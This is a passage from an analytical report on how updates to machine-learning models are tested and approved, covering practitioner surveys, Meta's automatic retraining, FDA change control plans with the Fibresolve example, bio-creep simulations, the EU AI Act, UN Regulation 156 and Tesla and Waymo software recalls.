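The teams did plenty of testing, however. Ten of the 18 described releasing new models or model changes in stages, starting with a test system or a small share of users. Some first ran the new model in "shadow mode", where it made predictions on live data but users did not see them. A manager in advertising said that some models needed approval from across the organisation, and an engineer on autonomous vehicles said the team queued changes and evaluated them in order. Teams also kept records of changes to the live system in case they needed to roll them back.

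It is less clear how much of this applied to routine retraining. The engineer whose team retrained daily described using shadow mode to try out new features, which are changes that somebody proposes. Another said that testing a new feature idea took over three months, which is too long for a model that is retrained every day.

More recent interviews suggest that software is replacing some human checks. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025 for *It Comes in Notebooks*. All of them developed their first models in notebooks, which let a programmer run a few lines of code at a time and look at the result before continuing. When they turned this work into an automatic pipeline, nobody was watching the intermediate results any more, so they had to write software checks instead.

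Some of these checks were strict. One practitioner made the pipeline stop if the data fell below a quality threshold, and two tested their models on data that shifted from week to week. Others ran trials on live users or kept records of which inputs had produced which predictions. One couldn't keep such records because the client data was too sensitive to store. The study lists 23 kinds of engineering work involved in moving to production, and none of them is a person's approval of a retrained model. Moving from notebooks to ordinary program files did make it easier for colleagues to review code.

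Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. Of these, 77% monitored their live systems. Monitoring software often started retraining automatically when performance fell. Only one respondent named tracking model versions and updates as a monitoring priority. This probably understates interest in it, because it was not a listed option and the respondent had to write it in.

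A system at Meta shows how little human involvement a release can need. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how fast each of the company's AI training jobs would run on different types of chip. Every night, software retrains the model on 30 days of records, covering about 750,000 attempts to run a job, and tests it on a day left out of the training data. The software then changes a pointer, a stored reference that other programs use to find the version to load, and the new model goes live "without a code change". The paper mentions no minimum score for a new version and no approval step.

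This seems reasonable for the task. A bad prediction wastes computing time, a separate scheduler makes the final choice of chip, and if the model fails to load, the scheduler runs without it. Staff can also switch the system off for one type of job at a time. The records would be inadequate for a chemical plant, though, because Meta keeps old versions only for a limited period, whereas OSHA expects plants to keep records of equipment changes for the life of the process.

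### What industrial users know about their systems

The evidence closest to process safety comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collects 247 examples of AI use in 14 sectors, including chemicals, construction and manufacturing. Some came from the regulator's staff, and 150 came from an anonymous online survey that ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn.

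About a quarter of the examples involved health and safety management, often with language models drafting risk assessments and other documents. Another 21% involved controlling plant or equipment. One reported use was to set limits on fill levels as conditions changed. This use deserves particular attention because a model that can change a safety limit is harder to contain than one that must stay within it.

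Respondents gave the type of AI as "don't know" in 6–11% of cases across the broad categories of use. For computer vision, which includes cameras that check whether workers are wearing protective equipment, the figure was 23.5%, though that is only about six of roughly 25 examples. Chambers and colleagues suspect that companies buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. A buyer who does not know that a product contains a learned model is unlikely to ask when its supplier will retrain it.

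Respondents reported a wide range of safeguards, including testing systems before putting them into operation, monitoring their performance, requiring human approval for safety-critical outputs, and keeping separate safety systems that did not use AI. Some reported regular audits or reviews by third parties. Chambers and colleagues do not report how many respondents used each safeguard, and they relied on respondents' own descriptions.

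None of the survey's seven questions was about updates or retraining, so the findings don't show whether companies test updates or neglect them. A company that had tested only the first version could truthfully report thorough testing before deployment. The sample was also self-selected, as the researchers acknowledge. A question about who approves a new version and whether the user hears about it beforehand would be useful in the next survey.

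### Five reasons review is skipped

When retraining is scheduled, nobody has to propose the change or give a reason for it. Meta's system and Liveline's pipeline show that some companies work this way, but the surveys did not count how many.

Automatic retraining removes the person who would propose the change, and that person would also have looked at the data. *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models* (Brower-Sinning, 2021) described the difference. A data scientist who retrains a model by hand first compares the old and new data, examines where the model failed and the consequences of its mistakes, and decides which data to use. Automatic pipelines at the time only refitted the old model to new data. Automatic retraining also gives colleagues no proposal to read, and reading one can catch errors. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a proposed code change that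 had accidentally reversed the correct answers in the training data. A colleague noticed while reading the code, and the engineer thought the error would otherwise have been almost impossible to find.

A retraining pipeline can be designed to include a review. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, treats each retrained model as "a candidate, not an automatic replacement". Reviewers compare the new model with the current one and the fallback, check for regressions in important categories, and record who approved it. The paper proposes this process but gives no evidence that companies follow it.

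An update that doesn't change any code can also skip review, because many companies' checks start when a programmer edits a program. CrowdStrike's own documents are strong evidence that this happened there, but they concern one company and a file of detection rules. There is less evidence that it happens with models. Meta describes releasing a model without a code change as a convenience, while CrowdStrike reviewed its models along with its code. Engineers at several large companies told Shankar and colleagues that they preferred to make changes in configuration files, partly because small changes were easier to review. Evidently, changes to data files are sometimes reviewed too.

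A good average score can make further review seem unnecessary. The experiments on negative flips are strong evidence that averages hide new failures, and Meta's test shows how easily this can happen in practice. Its accuracy score is the share of all job attempts for which the predicted speed is within 20% of the real one:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of attempts × accuracy), summed over the types of job.

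Suppose one type makes up 1% of attempts, and a new version's accuracy on it falls from 80% to zero. The overall score drops by 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because the score varied between 73.5% and 80.6% over 30 nights. An earlier version of the test was worse because it scored the model on data from the period it was trained on, which overstated accuracy by more than 20 points.

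Some teams do look beyond averages. An engineering manager in autonomous vehicles told Shankar and colleagues that the team had to test specific situations, such as pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts. At another company, three people met every week to go through the model's failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases for future tests. This is a form of review, but it mostly finds hazards that have already caused a failure, while a hazard review is also supposed to find those that haven't.

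Customers who want to review a pushed update may be unable to. CrowdStrike's customers had no way to examine or delay the July file, and the supplier's knowledge did not help them because its validator relied on the same mistaken assumption. The British survey suggests that some industrial users would not know what to ask. Neither source measures how often suppliers change models without notice. Hosted language models that have changed while people were using them are more direct evidence of the problem.

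Delaying an update also carries risk, because the model in use may be getting worse. Askari and colleagues tested Meta's model on unfamiliar work by removing one family of AI models from its training data. Accuracy on jobs from that family fell by almost 50 percentage points. The test covered only 312 job attempts on one day, but it suggests that delay can leave a model much less accurate when new kinds of work arrive. It does not show how quickly accuracy falls when the work stays much the same.

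A team would need to know that rate to decide whether it has time for a review, but there seems to be little research on it. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that outdated models are a common and costly problem in industry, but that few studies directly address when to retrain them. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) reports that practitioners take "best practices" from software suppliers' documentation without knowing how useful they are.

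Skipping communication to save time can lead to expensive errors. In an interview with Shome and colleagues, one practitioner described a team that deliberately did not tell the operations staff about its development decisions, to avoid coordinating with them. A change to a database query then introduced errors that did not stop the pipeline but gradually made the model less accurate. The practitioner thought the damage could have come close to millions of euros. The company responded by adding automatic alerts.

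Other teams accept the delay. The autonomous-vehicle engineer with the evaluation queue told Shankar and colleagues that the team would "much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad". The drawbacks of waiting are a good reason to make review fast, and to skip it when mistakes do little damage, as at Meta. They are a weak reason to skip it where a mistake could injure someone, particularly if nobody has measured how much accuracy the model would lose during a one- or two-day review.

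## Medical devices whose updates are approved in advance

A company can shorten the wait for an update by having part of the review done before the new version exists. United States law has allowed makers of medical devices to do this since December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise significant changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

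The ordinary route produces many applications. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count 53,315 applications to change the 1,678 devices of every kind that FDA had approved by its strictest route by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. They also report that approval has taken more than a year for some AI devices, which would make it impossible to retrain a model every few months.

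### What a plan contains

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is FDA's current guidance on plans for AI. It keeps the three-part plan of the previous edition, from 2024.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer expects to make. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age.

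The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, the retraining method, the scores a new version must reach, and how users will hear about the change. The protocol is a release gate with thresholds that an outside reviewer has examined, whereas Liveline set its own. The manufacturer must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA, but keeps it on file instead.

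The impact assessment is the part closest to a hazard review. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff said the assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the changes.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer checks whether each change is on the list and whether the new version passed the tests, using the methods in the protocol. If both conditions are met, the manufacturer records the change and releases it. Federal quality rules still require the company to review and approve the change internally, so somebody there has to take responsibility for each version even though FDA does not see it.

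Most significant changes that are not on the list still need a new application, as do most listed changes that fail their tests or depart from the protocol. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too, and a plan cannot give a device a new intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether a new application is needed. A departure from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

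The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains and installs a model automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit what such updates can change. But a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

Under the plan, FDA reviews a class of changes in advance instead of each change individually. This saves work but limits what the reviewers can find. If a manufacturer plans to add lung capacity as an input, for example, they can ask what the software will do when the measurement is missing or wrong, but they cannot look for faults in a network that nobody has trained yet. Only the tests in the protocol can find those faults, so the choice of test patients and pass marks matters more than it would if FDA also examined the finished model.

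### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA in California, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy to do so. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the company developed under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

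Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds another neural network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the outputs of the old and new networks. If the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Sensitivity, the share of IPF patients that the software identified, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly classified as not having IPF, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of patients.

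These percentages are enough to work out how many patients got a different answer. The versions disagreed on 3.3% of 300, which is 10 patients. Version 1 was right about 34 of the 83 IPF patients and 188 of the 217 others, a total of 222. Version 2 was right about 37 and 191, a total of 228. Since the software only answers yes or no, each of the 10 changed answers either corrected a mistake or introduced one:

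corrected + newly wrong = 10

corrected − newly wrong = 228 − 222 = 6

The update therefore corrected eight answers and made two newly wrong, a negative flip rate of 2/300, or 0.7%.

Other results in the paper indicate how version 2 misclassified the two patients. Among the 100 patients left after the researchers excluded those with IPF or diseases in three other groups, version 1 classified 89 correctly and version 2 classified 88 correctly, so at least one new error was a false alarm. The other was probably a missed case of IPF. The researchers calculated a confidence interval for the change in sensitivity by repeatedly resampling the patients. The interval extends below zero, which could hardly happen unless version 2 had missed a case that version 1 had detected.

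| | Version 1 right | Version 2 right | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 patients with IPF | 34 | 37 | 4 | 1 |
| 217 patients without IPF | 188 | 191 | 4 | 1 |
| All 300 | 222 | 228 | 8 | 2 |

The same exclusions show that three of the four corrected false alarms were in patients whose lung disease the specialists could not classify. The study counts "not IPF" as the right answer for these patients, but their diagnoses are the least certain in the group, so this part of the improvement is less convincing than the rest.

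The improvement could also be luck. If version 2 were no better than version 1, each change would be as likely to make an answer worse as better, and a split at least as favourable as eight to two would happen about 5% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 1.00. That value looks odd beside a split of eight to two. The likely explanation is that their test compared how many patients each version flagged as having IPF, which was 63 for both.

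The plan required only that version 2 be non-inferior, meaning that the data had to rule out a decline of more than 10 percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. Version 2 passed easily, with 95% confidence intervals for the change of −1.2 to +9.1 points in sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 points in specificity.

By a rough calculation, the margin would also have allowed a version that missed four more of the 83 IPF patients and caught no new ones, which would have lowered sensitivity by almost 5 points. That version might have failed a separate requirement to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

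The company based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. For sensitivity, that was 31.0%, exactly 10 points below the measured value. The drawback of this method is that a smaller original study produces a wider interval, which lets the company allow a larger decline later.

Only 10 answers changed, so a lung specialist could have reviewed them all in an afternoon. The paper describes no such review. A review would have been little help in estimating how often version 2 fails, but it might have shown why the new network missed a patient whom the old one had caught, and whether other patients would be at risk for the same reason.

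### Testing on the same patients again

IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients to get authorisation for version 1. Reusing them meant that both versions were tested on the same cases, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. The diagnoses were also unusually reliable, because 94.7% of the patients had surgical tissue samples. Assembling a similar group for every update would be slow and expensive, and patients would wait longer for better software.

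But a test becomes less informative each time a developer uses it. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate versions, none of them truly better than the old one, and each changes 10 answers. The chance that at least one of them shows a split of eight to two or better is

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 68%.

If the company releases the version that scores best, it will probably report an improvement that does not exist. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this. The researchers describe a single change specified in advance, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. But the risk grows with later versions, because the developers will know more about which of the 300 patients their software gets wrong.

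Testing on an old group of patients also misses anything that has changed since. These patients came from two American centres and entered the source registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so a version that fails on scanners introduced in 2025 could still pass. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new, independent validation. A plan could address both problems by requiring some new patients for each update and keeping the old group for comparison.

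### How small declines add up

A non-inferiority margin causes little trouble in a single update. The danger comes from repetition. If a company compares each version with the one before it, and every version is worse by the full margin m, then after n updates the total decline is

n × m.

If the company always compares updates with the original version, the total drop in a score cannot exceed the margin m, apart from errors in the tests. With a margin of 5 points, ten updates could lower a score by at most 50 points if each is compared with the previous version, and by at most 5 if each is compared with the original.

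This could happen with Fibresolve if, for example, each of five updates missed four more IPF patients than the version before it. Each update would satisfy the 10-point margin against its predecessor, but together they would reduce the number of patients found from 34 of 83 to 14, and the sensitivity from 41% to 17%. The fixed target of 30% is useful because it would stop this decline.

Drug researchers call the effect bio-creep. It can occur when they test each new drug against the latest approved one rather than the best. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how it might affect medical software. In their simulations, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed new versions of a model that gave yes-or-no answers, and an automatic rule decided which to approve. The margin was 5 points for both sensitivity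 and specificity. Most rules also required a new version to be better on at least one of the two.

In one simulation, every proposal made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse. Each step looked like a reasonable trade, but two steps together made the model worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. A third simulated honest routine retraining, in which the manufacturer refitted the same kind of model to a growing dataset.

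| Approval rule | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Routine retraining: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

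In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version allowed bio-creep. The rule approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity and specificity each fell by about 7 points. Comparing each update with the original version almost entirely prevented these declines.

The rule of comparing each new version with the original model did badly in the second simulation for a different reason. The original was weak, so after the early improvements, a new version could be much worse than the current one and still beat the original. The rule approved about 42 updates and lost roughly half of the improvement. Comparing with the original therefore protects patients from a model much worse than the one FDA authorised, but it does not protect later gains.

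The last rule in the table avoids both problems by requiring a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the errors that build up when a company runs many tests. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad version, 20 independent tests of bad versions have a 64% chance of approving at least one. Feng and colleagues gave the rule a budget for such errors. Each test uses part of the budget, and the rule restores that part after a set period. Over any 15 time steps, the expected number of bad approvals stayed at or below 0.2. A variant that added to the budget whenever a new version proved clearly superior gave almost the same results in these three simulations.

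Feng and colleagues conclude that their rules reduce bio-creep without much loss of good updates. This seems a little optimistic given the results in the routine-retraining column. Sensitivity eventually reached about 95% under all the rules that allowed updates, but the cautious rules took longer to approve improvements. Average sensitivity over the whole period was about 10 points lower with the strictest rule than with no testing. For a disease that doctors need to catch early, that delay would also harm patients.

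The simulations also assumed a stable population and fresh data for every test. In another experiment, the researchers let the ranking of the models change over time, so that a bad version could look good for a while. The strictest rule did worse than never updating, with an average sensitivity of 68.7% against 71.2%. This limitation is serious because changing conditions are one of the main reasons to retrain. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), examines how to control errors when the data shift.

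Feng and colleagues used simulations, some of them designed to provoke the fault, so their results do not show that real manufacturers' devices are getting worse. Bio-creep is still worth taking seriously because the arithmetic behind it is simple, and it applies equally to the distillation column that gets 0.2°C hotter with each monthly model. Feng and colleagues also suggest letting an automatic rule handle updates for a couple of years at a time and then having experts carry out a full analysis, which would suit a chemical plant well.

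US law already guards against one form of bio-creep. Many devices reach the market because FDA accepts that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that FDA authorised before those changes. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

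Comparing the updated model's overall scores with the original's can still miss negative flips, which are cases the original got right and the update gets wrong. To detect them, a manufacturer would have to compare the two versions patient by patient.

### Why few devices have a plan

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found 43 (5.4%) predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) among 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. A list of modifications was reported for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%.

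About three-quarters reported how the manufacturer would tell users about a change. In 70% of these, the manufacturer would revise the label or instructions, in 33% it would show a message in the software, and in 30% it would write to users directly. A doctor who has used a device for a year has little reason to reread the instructions, so many users could miss an update.

Timing explains part of the low uptake. FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, when nearly two of the three years had passed. Use seems to be growing. Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 in radiology alone by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025.

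Plans are also optional, and many manufacturers may not intend to change their models enough to need one. They only have to record small changes that don't require an application. For manufacturers that expect larger changes, the main difficulty is probably that they must specify the changes and the tests before they know what the next model will look like. If a better method appears a year later, they may have to apply again anyway. A mistake in following the plan can also make the device illegal to sell.

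Cost and inexperience seem to be weaker explanations, because Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally obtain a plan. They conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain. Surveying manufacturers that decided against a plan would be more informative than continuing to count those that have one.

Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about existing plans. The radiology review scored public summaries against eight items drawn from FDA's guidance, and the average score was five. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a drift trigger, which is a measured decline that would set off retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot see them, so it cannot tell whether anyone would notice the model getting worse. FDA's records were also unreliable. Its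 database and the individual summaries disagreed on 9 of the 34 devices.

### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act, which covers many kinds of product, has a similar but shorter provision. The Act treats most medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment as high-risk. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. It needs another after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose. Changes that the provider declared at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

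The Act does not specify how detailed the declaration must be. It leaves the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and Carvalho and colleagues find the present wording vague. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) proposes a strict reading until official standards appear, under which retraining is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the device's technical documents. Version 2 of Fibresolve would then probably have needed a new assessment in Europe, even though its scores went up, unless IMVARIA had declared the change beforehand. That requirement seems right, given the two new errors.

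These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026, delayed the high-risk requirements until August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate existing device law, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

Europe's separate law on medical devices currently has no equivalent of the American plan. An update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell a model that stays fixed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would introduce predetermined change control plans. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, expect adoption in 2027 or 2028, if at all. They welcome the plans but note that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, which excludes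 models that keep learning in ways nobody specified. One of the researchers works for Philips, a medical device manufacturer, but American manufacturers face the same restriction.

Another difficulty is that the manufacturer may not control the model. Khan and Saeed give the example of a tool that advises patients how urgently they need care and is built on another company's language model. The supplier retrains its model, and the tool starts ranking patients differently although its maker has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification. The maker would test the tool again, compare the results with the earlier ones, and return to the last validated version during the assessment. This depends on the supplier giving notice and keeping the old model available, so they recommend requiring the supplier by contract to report such changes.

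## Vehicles and machinery: rules that require a record of each update

Carmakers in Europe also need official approval before they sell a car. An authority tests one example and grants a type approval, which covers every car built to the same design. Carmakers can now update the software in those cars over a mobile network, so a car on the road may soon differ from the one the authority tested.

UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in January 2021, requires carmakers to assess and record each software update. The EU, Britain and Japan apply it, but the United States does not.

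### What a carmaker has to do

A carmaker must first set up a software update management system, a set of company procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check again at any time, and can withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. It also tests a vehicle to confirm that the company does what its documents describe. The audit is similar to a manager approving a whole retraining pipeline, except that the approver works outside the company.

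For each update, the carmaker must establish which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with their last known software and hardware, and which other systems depend on the ones it changes. The carmaker must then assess whether the update affects any approved system, whether it adds or alters a function, and whether the original test results still cover the vehicle. It must also consider effects on any other system the vehicle needs to operate safely. This last duty comes closest to a hazard review, but the Regulation prescribes no method for it and does not require a reviewer independent of the developers.

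If an update affects an approval, the carmaker has to involve the authority. Zastrow's (2021) slides for the carmaker Stellantis show the company applying to extend the existing approval or get a new one before it updates cars already on the road.

The carmaker must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the company sought approval, and confirmation that the new version passed its tests. It must also describe the approved systems before and after the update, and keep data for each software version, such as a checksum, a short value computed from the file and used to identify it.

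Before an update is installed, owners must be able to find out its purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the carmaker must be able to tell them whether the update succeeded. One notice can cover a group of similar updates. The Regulation does not require the owner's consent.

Cars may also carry a software identification number, the RXSWIN, for each approval that depends on software. The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so R79SWIN covers steering. An inspector can read the identification number through the car's diagnostic socket and look up the approved software in the carmaker's register. A carmaker that does not store these numbers on the car must declare the software versions to the authority.

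### An update to Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. It is a learned controller that Tesla says was trained on billions of kilometres of driving (Electrek, 2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. The approval used an EU procedure for technology that does not fit existing requirements, which requires the applicant to show at least equivalent safety, according to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026).

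RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a first review that took more than 18 months and used over 1,000 of the authority's own test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. RDW's data experts also independently checked Tesla's statistical analysis.

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The update cut this margin to 10%, which allows 55 km/h in the same zone. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), the margin would also return to zero each time the car started, and other speed-related features would be off by default.

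The published changes concern settings and the system's name, and there is no indication that Tesla also retrained the network. They are still a useful test of the Regulation because they affect how fast the car drives.

Tesla first has to register the new version and its checksum and confirm that it suits the target vehicles, here those with the fourth generation of Tesla's driving computer. It then has to assess whether the update alters an approved function. A lower speed margin does, so Tesla had reason to go to the authority. The Dutch approval also sets a stricter condition than the Regulation's general text. The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) reports that Tesla must check any significant software update with RDW in advance.

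RDW then assessed the changes and concluded that they would not harm the system's operation or driving performance, or have unexpected effects. The existing approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW left the approval documents unchanged. It informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the Dutch approval. Tesla could then notify owners and send the update over the air.

The identification number probably did not have to change. Under the 2021 text, a carmaker must update it only if the modification "leads to a type approval extension or to a new type approval", and this change led to neither. An inspector could not tell from that number alone whether a car might do 75 km/h in a 50 zone or was limited to 55, but the more detailed register of versions and checksums would show the difference.

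Unlike the CrowdStrike update, this one was looked at by someone outside the company before its release. But Tesla also had a reason to want the change that had little to do with any hazard review. Germany had said it would support EU-wide approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the margin to 10%. The vote on that approval may take place on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). San Vicente (2026) reports in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a requirement for hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

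### Would new parameters change the number?

If Tesla retrained the network and changed nothing else, the new parameters would still count as software, because the Regulation defines software as "digital data and instruction". Installing them would be an update, which Tesla would have to assess, record and tell owners about. The Regulation is clearer here than OSHA's rule for chemical plants, and it does not allow CrowdStrike's distinction between content and code.

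New parameters alone would not change the identification number, however. It changes only if the update needs an extended or new approval.

| Update | Version and checksum | Identification number |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network that the existing approval still covers | Change | Need not change |
| Tesla's lower speed margin, November 2026 | Change | Need not change |
| Retrained network that needs an extended approval | Change | Must change |

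The choice between the first and last rows depends largely on whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and the carmaker judges this first. An engineer can usually say which tests a new brake pedal sensor affects, but this is much harder for a network. Yan and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change which cases a network gets wrong. RDW's 1,000 test runs would therefore describe only the network it tested on a strict reading, and each retraining would need a new set, but on a lenient reading they would cover any network with the same functions.

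The strict reading would be unworkable if it meant repeating 18 months of assessment. Under the lenient reading, nearly every retrained model counts as a replacement in kind. An authority could choose a middle course by repeating a fixed set of test runs on each new network and studying the negative flips. Some updates would be hard to fit under the old approval on any reading. The Next Web (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the forthcoming version 15 as having ten times as many parameters as its predecessor.

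Driving data collected after approval helps, but it also belongs to particular versions. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define a relevant incident. If incidents occur at random and none occurs in d kilometres, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

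3 / d,

which here is one per 8 million kilometres. This holds only if the software stayed the same. The cars had covered roughly 350,000 kilometres a day since April, so a version that had been in use for two weeks would have about 5 million kilometres behind it. The same calculation would then rule out only rates above one per 1.7 million kilometres. RDW has raised Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly for the time being, and those reports would be most informative if they gave the distance and incidents for each version separately.

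The numbering rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* records that governments adopted a first series of amendments to the Regulation in November 2025. A 2026 paper on how to interpret them, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would require a number for every approval that a carmaker assesses when it updates cars already on the road, unless the carmaker plans no updates to the approved system. France has proposed adding identification numbers to the separate UN regulations on particular systems, including driver assistance. More numbers would make cars easier to inspect, but would not show whether tests done before a network was retrained still cover it.

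### The American way: recall after the fault

American carmakers do not need type approval. They certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. RDW stresses this difference when people compare the two versions of Tesla's software. If the maker or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finds a safety defect, the maker has to file a recall report and correct the fault free of charge. For software, the correction is usually another update. The public record therefore begins when a defect is found, not whenever the maker changes the software.

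Tesla's recall 21V-846 shows how quickly a company can correct a faulty update. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its driving software to owners who were testing it. When a car woke from certain standby modes, a communication fault between two chips could make the networks that process video run irregularly. The car could then misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles and brake hard for no reason. Owners complained within hours. Tesla restored the earlier version, then sent out a corrected one, and almost all of the 11,704 vehicles had it within a week. The rollback limited the danger because the fault appeared early and Tesla knew which cars had the new version.

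Another recall, 22V-037, concerned behaviour that Tesla intended. From October 2020, a software update let its cars roll through some junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla removed the feature from 53,822 vehicles in early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA. Even a perfect version log would have helped little, because Tesla already knew which release had introduced the behaviour. The release lacked a reviewer with the authority to object, and that reviewer would have needed little understanding of neural networks.

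Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed recall 25E-034 in May 2025 for 1,212 vehicles whose software could cause them to hit gates, chains and similar barriers. It had released the corrected software the previous November, about six months before it filed this formal record of the defect.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses. It had finished installing new software by 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. A recall record can show that a car received the intended fix, but not that the behaviour has stopped. For a learned system, engineers have to check this by testing the new version in many variations of the situation that caused the trouble, because they cannot confirm it by pointing to a corrected line of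 code.

Recalls have an advantage over Europe's records because anyone can read them. RDW says it cannot always publish the substance of its reviews because carmakers share commercially sensitive information with it. Under a recall system, however, one update may introduce a fault and another quietly remove it without leaving a public trace, if the maker never decides that the fault was a safety defect.

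### Machines that learn in factories

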